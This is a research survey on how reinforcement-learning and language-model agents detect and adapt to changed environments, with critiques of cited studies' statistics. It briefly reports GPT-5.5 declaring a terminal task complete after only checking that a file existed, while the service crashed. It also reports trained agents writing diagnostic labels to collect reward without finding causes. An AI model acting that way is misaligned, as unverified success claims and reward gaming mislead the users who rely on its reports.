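Mustafa and colleagues report that the adapted car broke no constraints, but this can't be literally true. The target moves 2 metres sideways in an instant, so a car within 1 metre of the old target must be more than 1 metre from the new one. A bigger limitation is that they compared the monitor only with a controller whose weights stayed fixed, and not with another kind of alarm or a simpler response such as always putting more weight on position.

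### The Agency Circuit

Shahid (2026), in *The Agency Circuit*, adds a symbolic rule to a deep Q-network to help an agent that gets stuck after repeated penalties. The agent has to cross a 20 by 20 grid to a goal worth 10 points. In the middle is a 5 by 5 trap where every action brings a penalty. A neural network looks at the last 50 steps and predicts how much punishment is coming, which Shahid calls helplessness. The rule forces a random move if three conditions hold:

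- helplessness is above 0.8
- the agent is in the trap
- the rule has not forced a move in the last 10 steps

In 10 runs, an ordinary deep Q-network and one with the curiosity reward from ICM almost never reached the goal, but the agent with the rule usually did. It also did well when Shahid froze its policy and changed the trap so that moves failed 90 percent of the time or sent the agent back to the start. This was a real change of environment, but the other agents had never solved the original task, so the test can't show which agent recovers best.

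Shahid also gave the rule the trap's location, which the other agents didn't have. The changed traps were in the same place. The experiments don't show that the helplessness signal was necessary, because they didn't include an agent that made random moves whenever it was in the trap, or one that made them on a timer.

The published settings make the result harder to explain. Each forced move raises a "control" value *c* towards 1, and the rule multiplies helplessness by (1 − *c*) before comparing it with the threshold. *c* then shrinks by 0.5 percent per step. Even at maximum helplessness, the rule can't act again until *c* falls below 0.2, which takes about 320 steps from a value near 1. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so the rule can force only about two moves per episode. An ordinary Q-learner with an exploration rate of 0.1, the lowest used in the study, makes about 50 random moves in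 500 steps.

It is hard to see how two more random moves could turn almost certain failure into regular success. Performance did fall when Shahid set the helplessness threshold very high, which suggests that the interventions matter, but the study doesn't establish why.

### Detecting a change with statistics

Change-point detection is a branch of statistics that looks for the moment when the process producing a series of observations changes. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, based their monitor on a standard method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each observation, CUSUM updates a running total *W*:

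*W* ← max(0, *W* + ln [ *p*₁(observation) / *p*₀(observation) ])

Here *p*₀ is the probability of the observation if nothing has changed, and *p*₁ is its probability after the change. The total rises when *p*₁ is greater than *p*₀ and falls when it is smaller, but never below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose a key opens a door 90 percent of the time, and after a change it works only 30 percent of the time. Each failure adds ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.95, and each success subtracts ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.10. To keep false alarms down to at most one per 1,000 attempts on average, the threshold should be ln(1,000), or about 6.91. If the key fails twice, works once and then fails three times, the total goes like this:

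| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Running total | 1.95 | 3.89 | 2.79 | 4.74 | 6.69 | 8.63 |

The CUSUM alarm goes off at the sixth attempt, while WorldCloner's rule of two failures in a row would have responded at the second. But with a key that normally fails 10 percent of the time, WorldCloner's rule would also raise a false alarm about once every 110 attempts, much more often than CUSUM would.

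The expected delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average amount each observation adds after the change. In this example it is 6.91/1.03, or about seven attempts. If the key's success rate fell only from 90 to 80 percent, each attempt would add 0.044 on average, and detection would take about 156 attempts. Small changes take much longer to detect, but they usually do less harm in the meantime.

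### Switching to another model and policy

The detector in the example needs to start with a model of how the door will behave after the change. Alegre and colleagues avoid this requirement by building a library of learned models, each with its own policy. Each model predicts the next state and reward under one set of conditions, such as normal operation, wind or a damaged robot. The agent switches to another model's policy when that model fits recent experience better, and starts a new model and policy when none fits.

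This method outperformed standard reinforcement learners, with and without learned models, on simulated continuous-control tasks. It also outperformed meta-learning methods, which train an agent on many conditions in advance, especially when the new conditions were unlike those in training. A monitor without written rules can therefore help a neural agent. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the detector from that of the library, which has an obvious advantage if old conditions return.

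What a detector tracks also matters. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rewards are often noisy, which can make a detector unstable and delay its alarm. In *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) developed a test that uses stored data to check whether the best policy has changed, not just whether the world has. Such a test could help stop a monitor like the simple one of 2006 from erasing a policy that is still the best.

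*DARLING* (2026) extends the scheduled checks and restarts described earlier from bandits to reinforcement learning, where transitions can change as well as rewards. It keeps a separate record for every combination of state, action and step within an episode. In an 8 by 8 grid with four moves and 20-step episodes, it needs 5,120 records for rewards and more for transitions. Keeping such records would be impractical if the states were camera images.

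### A changed world or corrupted rewards

A sudden rise in prediction errors can mean that the world has changed, or that the agent is receiving false rewards. The agent should learn quickly and explore if the world has changed, but rely on its old values and learn less from the new data if a faulty sensor is corrupting the rewards.

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 and receives −10. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate falls to 0, but with a rate of 0.05 it falls only to 9. If the −10 was a false reading, the slower learner's estimate is still nearly correct. If the reward really has changed to −10, the slower learner's estimate will still be about 2 after ten visits, while the faster learner's will reach −5 after two.

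*Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) presents a monitor for unreliable learning signals. It tracks how much the errors in the agent's value predictions vary. When the errors become less stable, a "trust" score falls quickly, and the agent's learning rate is meant to fall with it. When they stabilize, trust recovers slowly. In one of the paper's examples, a program that schedules machine maintenance using faulty sensors would learn cautiously until the readings became stable again.

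Zhang and colleagues took 23 saved policies from one PPO training run, resumed training, and for a while randomly reversed the sign of PPO's advantage estimates. The rewards and the environment stayed the same, although the paper's abstract describes tests with corrupted rewards. Advantage estimates measure how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted, so reversing one makes a good action look bad. If half of them are reversed, the useful signal averages out to zero. At 70 percent, one of the levels tested, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction on average.

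The monitor in these tests also differed from the one in the design. It tracked the agent's total reward instead of its prediction errors and cut the learning rate by 15 percent whenever that total fell sharply.

The monitored agent finished with a higher score than plain PPO in 13 of the 23 cases and recovered more efficiently in 12. A fair coin would come up heads at least 13 times in 23 tosses about a third of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a benefit. After moderate collapses, the monitored agent recovered more efficiently in six of eight cases, but a fair coin would come up heads at least six times in eight tosses about one time in seven.

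Slower learning may help with a corrupted signal, but it could harm the agent after a real change. Total reward would fall then too, so this monitor would slow learning just when the agent needed a new policy. The 2006 monitors have the opposite weakness, because a faulty reward sensor could make them erase a good policy.

Symbolic diagnosis may be most useful for distinguishing sensor failure from model error. If the reward sensor reports a loss but a second sensor shows that the agent has collected the object as usual, a rule could identify the reward sensor as the likely problem. The later version of the metacognitive loop has separate entries for sensor failure and model error for this reason. But none of the studies in this section tested whether a monitor could tell them apart.

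### A second network that judges the first

Vargas Mazuera (2025), in *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems*, tested whether a learned sense of confidence helps a deep Q-network. The system, MAPS, adds a small second network that places a high or low "wager" based on the difference between the main network's input and the main network's reconstruction of it. The second network is trained to bet high when the latest reward is above the recent average, and these training corrections also adjust the main network. The wager has no other effect, so it doesn't raise exploration, change the learning rate or trigger a reset.

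MAPS also includes a "cascade", which repeats the main network's calculation 50 times, each time blending 2 percent of the new activation with 98 percent of the old. The table gives average scores on five simplified Atari games after a million training steps, with three runs per version. It also includes an actor-critic learner for comparison.

| Game | Deep Q-network | With second network | With cascade | With both (MAPS) | Actor-critic |
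|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Asterix | 2.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Breakout | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| Space Invaders | 19.7 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 26.8 | 59.3 |
| Freeway | 29.0 | 25.0 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 0.2 |

The second network alone clearly helped in at most one game, Asterix. Vargas Mazuera marks that gain as statistically significant, but its *t* value of 2.22 is below the usual threshold of 2.78 for two groups of three runs. MAPS as a whole beat the deep Q-network by a clearer margin in Seaquest, Breakout and Space Invaders. Vargas Mazuera also says MAPS outperformed actor-critic in every game, although actor-critic scored much higher in Breakout and Space Invaders.

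It is also unclear why the cascade would affect the scores. In the published equations for the Q-network, all 50 passes use the same input, and the first pass already starts at the full activation. Blending a number with itself changes nothing, so any real effect must come from something the equations leave out. Training MAPS took about ten times as long as training the plain network.

These games didn't change during training. In a separate experiment, the agent learned four games in sequence, with 100,000 steps on each. A stored copy of the previous network helped it preserve old skills. With a second network, it kept an average of 45 percent of its earlier score after learning one new game, but the amount varied widely with the training settings. After two or more new games, its performance on the old ones fell to about the level of random play. The experiment measured how much the agent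 forgot, not how quickly it recovered from a change in a game it had mastered.

Learned confidence can also fail by barely changing. Xie found that the confidence signal was almost constant in the self-monitoring modules that had brought no benefit. In one run it averaged 0.47 over 10,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.002. An agent can't learn anything useful from a signal that stays the same whether the agent is safe or in danger. An explicit rule can avoid this problem by forcing a response, as in the Agency Circuit, but so can an ordinary statistical alarm.

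### Comparisons that would isolate the symbolic part

No published experiment seems to have tested the metacognitive loop itself on a deep Q-network. *MAPS* (2025), an earlier paper on the same architecture, cites the 2006 grid experiments as evidence that metacognition speeds up learning, but its second network is a different kind of monitor. The Agency Circuit comes closer because it notes a problem and responds with a rule, but it doesn't assess the cause and always responds the same way.

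A fair test of the symbolic part would use one deep Q-learner, one set of changes and one set of available responses. All the monitors would receive the same information, including any named facts about objects. Several comparisons would then separate the possible sources of a gain:

- To test symbolic detection, compare written rules with CUSUM and a learned detector. Tune all three to the same false-alarm rate and give them the same response.
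- To find out how much better detection could help, add an agent that the experimenter alerts at the exact moment of the change.
- To find out whether the timing of the response matters, add an agent that responds equally often but at random times.
- To test symbolic diagnosis, keep the alarm the same and let either written rules or a learned program choose the response. The changes must include some that need opposite responses, such as a moved reward and a faulty reward sensor.

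Existing studies cover parts of the comparison between symbolic and non-symbolic monitors. Anderson and colleagues paired one detector with several responses in 2006, but their sophisticated monitor changed the detector and the response together. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* describes a cleaner comparison without symbols, in which the same alarm triggers either discarding old experience or resetting the part of the network that predicts what happens next. Amador and Gierasimczuk added and removed logical components, but in a world that never changed. Badreddine and Spranger varied the agent's knowledge in a changing world, but people detected the changes. None of these studies compared a symbolic monitor with a non-symbolic one that had equivalent information, using the same learner, changes and responses.

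## Tests of language-model agents in changed software environments

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses actions by writing them as text, such as commands to run on a computer. Developers often train such agents with reinforcement learning, but the model's parameters normally stay fixed in use. If the environment changes, the agent has to adapt within a single attempt by reading error messages and trying something else. Researchers therefore measure how often it still finishes the task, rather than how many further training steps it needs.

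In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested agents that run commands in a text terminal. Most models succeeded much less often when a hidden change broke an assumption behind a method that used to work. Training on changed environments helped, as did making the agent label the purpose of each command. Other groups added external rule-based monitors, which helped most when a fault would otherwise have stopped the agent from finishing.

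### Building a test around an assumption

Instructions for a terminal task state what the agent must produce, but leave most facts about the computer unstated. Suppose the agent saves its output in a folder called /workspace. Nothing in the instructions guarantees that the folder is writable, yet the agent's method depends on it. AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), the system that Singh and colleagues built, turns such assumptions into tests:

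1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, such as a writable /workspace.
3. It proposes a change that breaks one assumption, builds the changed environment (here, one with a read-only /workspace) and writes a new reference solution.
4. AGNI runs the old and new reference solutions. The old one must fail and the new one must succeed.
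5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times with no notice of the change, and at least one attempt must succeed. AGNI rejects the task if any success didn't involve adapting to the change, or if any attempt cheated.

The instructions and the standard for success stay the same when the environment changes. If a folder is made read-only, for example, an agent could restore write access and then finish the task as before. Other changes block a common command, alter a configuration setting or store a file in a different text encoding.

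The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the changed ones. Singh and colleagues also tested a third version, whose instructions state what has changed but not what to do about it. The share of the gap that this information recovers is

(success when told − success when not told) / adaptation gap

If an agent succeeds on 90 percent of the original tasks, 60 percent of the changed tasks, and 81 percent of the changed tasks when told about the change, the gap is 30 percentage points. Telling the agent about the change recovers 21 of those points, or 70 percent of the gap.

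### Results for seven models

The tasks came from three existing collections. Each model attempted each version of a task five times. The table gives success rates in percent, before and after the change.

| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
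| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

The average gap was 30.7 points on the first set, 26.0 on the second and 16.5 on the third. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better to the changes. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the original tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but scored 12 points lower on the changed ones.

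The gap can mislead when models start from very different success rates. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds of its successes and GPT-5.5 only a tenth, yet their gaps were fairly similar, at 14.3 and 9.1 points.

Telling the agents what had changed closed an average of 71.7 percent of the gap on the first set, with individual models ranging from 59 to 82 percent. More reasoning before each action also helped some agents. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased GPT-5.4-mini's score on the changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 percent, but Kimi-2.6 did best at the medium setting.

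Newer models have come out since, including OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so these scores don't show what the best current agents can do. Some evidence suggests that newer models still miss changes. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explore an environment and describe how it works, before and after a change. The agents gave identical descriptions both times in 36.3 percent of eligible episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 65.6 percent of its eligible episodes.

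The adaptation gap also doesn't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. AGNI discards every change that leaves the old reference solution working, but many everyday changes to a computer don't affect the task. Singh and colleagues then chose the final pairs to cover a range of difficulty, so the average gap depends partly on the mix they chose. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, rated 72 percent of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for how plausibly they could arise in practice, but these ratings don't measure how often such changes occur.

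GPT-5.5's own scores should also be read with some caution. The changes target assumptions that it made, which tends to lower its scores, but AGNI kept only changes that it could sometimes overcome, which tends to raise them. The tests were still relevant to the other models, which used the changed part of the environment in more than 90 percent of their attempts.

### Noticing, diagnosing and revising

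Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label every step of the attempts on the first set. An agent "recognized" the change if it treated a result as unexpected, "diagnosed" it if it identified the cause well enough to respond, and "revised" its strategy if a new approach got past the obstacle.

| Share of attempts | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
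| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much less likely to work out the cause. It also repeated a failed approach in 41 percent of attempts, compared with 10 percent for GPT-5.5. Repetition also occurred in the Loud/Quiet benchmark, where agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2 percent of trials with faulty tools, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026).

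Singh and colleagues conclude that strong and weak agents differ mainly in what they do after recognizing a change. Their figures support this, but also suggest that the strongest model, GPT-5.5, fails mainly when it doesn't recognize the change. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 96 percent of the attempts in which it diagnosed the change, and these account for almost all its successes. It failed in 25.5 percent of all attempts, and most of those failures must have been among the 19.4 percent in which it never recognized the change. Grok-4.20's failures were spread fairly evenly among not recognizing the change, not diagnosing it, and failing after a diagnosis.

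One task shows how a strong model can miss a change. The agent had to build a login service and package it as a single file. In the changed environment, a setting pointed the service to a database file that didn't exist, so the service built normally but crashed when launched. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 launched it, read the error and fixed the setting. In another, it checked only that the packaged file existed and declared the task complete. A monitor that detects only errors would also have missed the problem, but one that checked whether the agent had launched the service before finishing could have caught it.

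The link between revision and success is partly built into the definition of revision, because a new approach counted as one only if it worked. The judge also saw a description of the change and whether the attempt had passed, so the labels aren't fully independent of the outcome.

### Training on changed environments

To see whether training could narrow the gap, Singh and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. They compared two methods:

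- GRPO, a relative of PPO, has the model attempt each task several times (16 here) and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. It needs no critic.
- ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print after each command.

They trained each method on 8,000 ordinary tasks. They also trained GRPO on two sets of the same size in which half the tasks were changed. In the unpaired set, the ordinary and changed tasks were unrelated. The paired set contained 4,000 tasks, each in its original and changed form. The table gives results on the 140 test pairs from Endless Terminals, none of which appeared in training.

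| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 62% |
| GRPO, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| GRPO, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |

Ordinary GRPO made the agent better at the tasks but no more robust, since the agent still lost four fifths of its successes after a change. Replacing half the training tasks with changed ones more than doubled success on the changed tests and barely lowered it on the original ones. Similar varied training helps game-playing agents, but AGNI bases its changes on the agent's own assumptions, so a designer doesn't have to list every possible change.

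Although ECHO never trained on a changed environment, it did nearly as well on changed tasks as GRPO with unpaired training. Learning to predict the terminal's output may help an agent predict more accurately what will happen, which would make unexpected output easier to detect. It may also make the agent more capable in general, since ECHO had the highest score on the original tasks. Singh and colleagues don't report training ECHO on changed environments, a combination that might have done better than either method alone.

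The benefit carried over only slightly to TB-Lite, where success on changed tasks rose from 2.7 percent with ordinary GRPO to 5.0 percent with paired training. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 24.6 to 35.5 percent on Endless Terminals and from 2.9 to 5.5 percent on TB-Lite.

### Making the agent name each step

Singh and colleagues also tested what they call meta-action reasoning. Before issuing each command, the agent must label the command's purpose as execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. The prompt includes guidance on when to use each label. For example, the agent should diagnose after an unexpected result and revise when the evidence shows that its current approach won't work.

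All the agents in the next table trained on the paired set. The last three also earned small extra rewards for particular patterns of behaviour.

| Version | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Labels added only at test time | 61.3% | 32.6% |
| Labels in training and testing | 64.3% | 37.9% |
| With rewards for recovering from errors and verifying | 69.6% | 38.0% |
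| With rewards for trying new fixes after a diagnosis | 53.9% | 25.1% |
| With rewards for new fixes, verifying and finishing | 67.0% | 38.8% |

Training with the labels raised success on changed tasks by 8.4 points. The extra rewards changed the agents' behavior much more than they improved adaptation. One scheme rewarded new fixes that followed a failed command and either a "revise" label or a "diagnose" label, which an agent can write without finding the cause. The agents used one of those labels soon after 88 percent of failures, up from 32 percent. But the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17 to 41 percent, and success on changed tasks fell by nearly 13 points.

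These labels provide only partly symbolic monitoring. They are explicit and human-readable, and they resemble the note, assess and guide steps of the metacognitive loop. But the same network writes the label, chooses the command and interprets both. No separate component holds an expectation, compares it with the result or rejects a bad diagnosis. The reward schemes come closer to symbolic monitoring because a fixed program checks the labels against what the commands did, but it runs only during training.

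It's also unclear how much the labels contributed, because the prompt that introduces them also contains sensible advice about investigating surprises and checking results. Testing a prompt with the same advice but no labels would have shown whether naming each step helps.

### Rule-based monitors for faulty tools

Several other 2026 studies did use an external monitor, mostly for agents that call software tools, such as a program that looks up an order. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks in which tools fail either openly, with an error message, or silently, with a wrong answer in the usual format, such as a negative stock count. Some failures go away if the agent tries again, and others persist.

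Across nine models, including GPT-5.5, recovery was about 37 points lower after silent failures than after open ones, even when the prompt warned of possible failures. The warning helped a lot in some cases. When a tool silently failed once, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task completion from 7 to 43 percent, compared with about 70 percent when nothing failed.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) adds a monitor that checks every tool result against simple rules. For example, a price must be positive, and an order number in the reply must match the one in the request. A program derives these rules from records of normal runs. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor attaches a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the note.

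On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent failures, the monitor raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the list of tools. Notes without the list did no better than no monitor, and adding the list back raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. A detailed description of the fault did no better than a general warning, although the test could have missed a difference smaller than about 18 points.

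The monitor also improved completion by 15 points, while a second language model that reviewed the agent's tool calls improved it by less than 4. The monitor added 7 percent to the cost of running the agent, compared with almost 500 percent for the reviewer. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a rule-based monitor and a neural one on the same agents and faults, although the reviewer checked each call before it ran and the monitor checked the result.

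Detection depended heavily on whether the rules could express the fault. The monitor caught about 80 percent of ToolMaze's silent failures, but only about 46 percent of a second set of faults, which were modelled on real incidents by someone who hadn't seen the types of rule it used. In the second set, it caught 83 percent of faults in structured values such as numbers and 22 percent of those hidden in plausible text. It did not increase task completion on this set, where agents without it already finished about two thirds of the tasks.

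False alarms were rare, and on tasks without faults the monitor made no difference on average. But at the pessimistic end of the statistical uncertainty, the monitor would be worth using only if at least 32 percent of tasks contained a fault. This threshold reflects the trade-off between true detections and false alarms described earlier.

### Rules for changed interfaces and repeated mistakes

ToolMaze's faults are closer to broken sensors than to a changed environment. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested lasting changes to tool interfaces in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*. They renamed a tool's inputs, added outdated examples to its description, and put similar tools beside it. Their monitor checks each call against the tool's current specification. If the call is invalid, the monitor gives the model a list of errors and lets it try again.

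This raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy after the changes from 71.7 to 81.3 percent on one set of tasks and from 58.0 to 80.5 percent on another. In separate runs, simply asking again raised accuracy by only one or two points, so the specific feedback mattered. That differs from the finding about Panthi and Abdelfattah's notes, probably because an agent that has used the wrong name for an input needs the right name, while an agent with a corrupted result needs another source.

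The monitor had the new specification from the start, so it didn't have to discover what had changed. It also couldn't detect a call that was valid but wrong. *OntoAct* (2026) describes WALL-E, which is closer to WorldCloner. WALL-E learns rules from mismatches between a language model's predictions and what happens, then uses those rules to veto actions.

Rules can also monitor the agent itself. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, used rules to detect when a programming agent was repeating itself, stuck in one phase of its work or about to submit an untested fix. A stronger language model then suggested the next step. With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, the success rate on a set of software problems rose from 21.8 to 34.1 percent. The rate was 28.8 percent when the stronger model was called every five steps without the rules,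 and 25.0 percent when the rules were used with mostly generic prewritten advice. The rules therefore seem to have made the stronger model's advice more useful, though these were ordinary programming tasks in which the environment did not change.

In some cases, rules reduce calls to the language model without raising the success rate. *SAGE* (2026) describes a household-task planner that checks each action against explicit conditions, such as having found an object before picking it up. When a step fails, the planner replans only the affected part of the task. In the test, it recovered from every failure, as did the methods that replanned the whole task, but it made less than half as many calls.

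Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, compared explicit recovery information with reinforcement learning, and also combined them. They gave Qwen3-4B a written memory of which tools could replace one another, how often agents had recovered from each kind of error, and when to retry, switch or stop. On 402 customer-service tasks with frequent tool failures, the results were:

| Version | Tasks completed |
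|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% |
| With the memory | 36.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 26.4% |
| With both | 40.8% |

The memory helped more than the training, and combining them helped most. But the original model completed 64.3 percent of the tasks when the tools worked, so the combination recovered less than half of the loss. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the combination raised completion by only 8 percentage points. The memory also updated its estimates after each test task using the benchmark's result for whether the agent had succeeded, information that an agent in ordinary use might not have.
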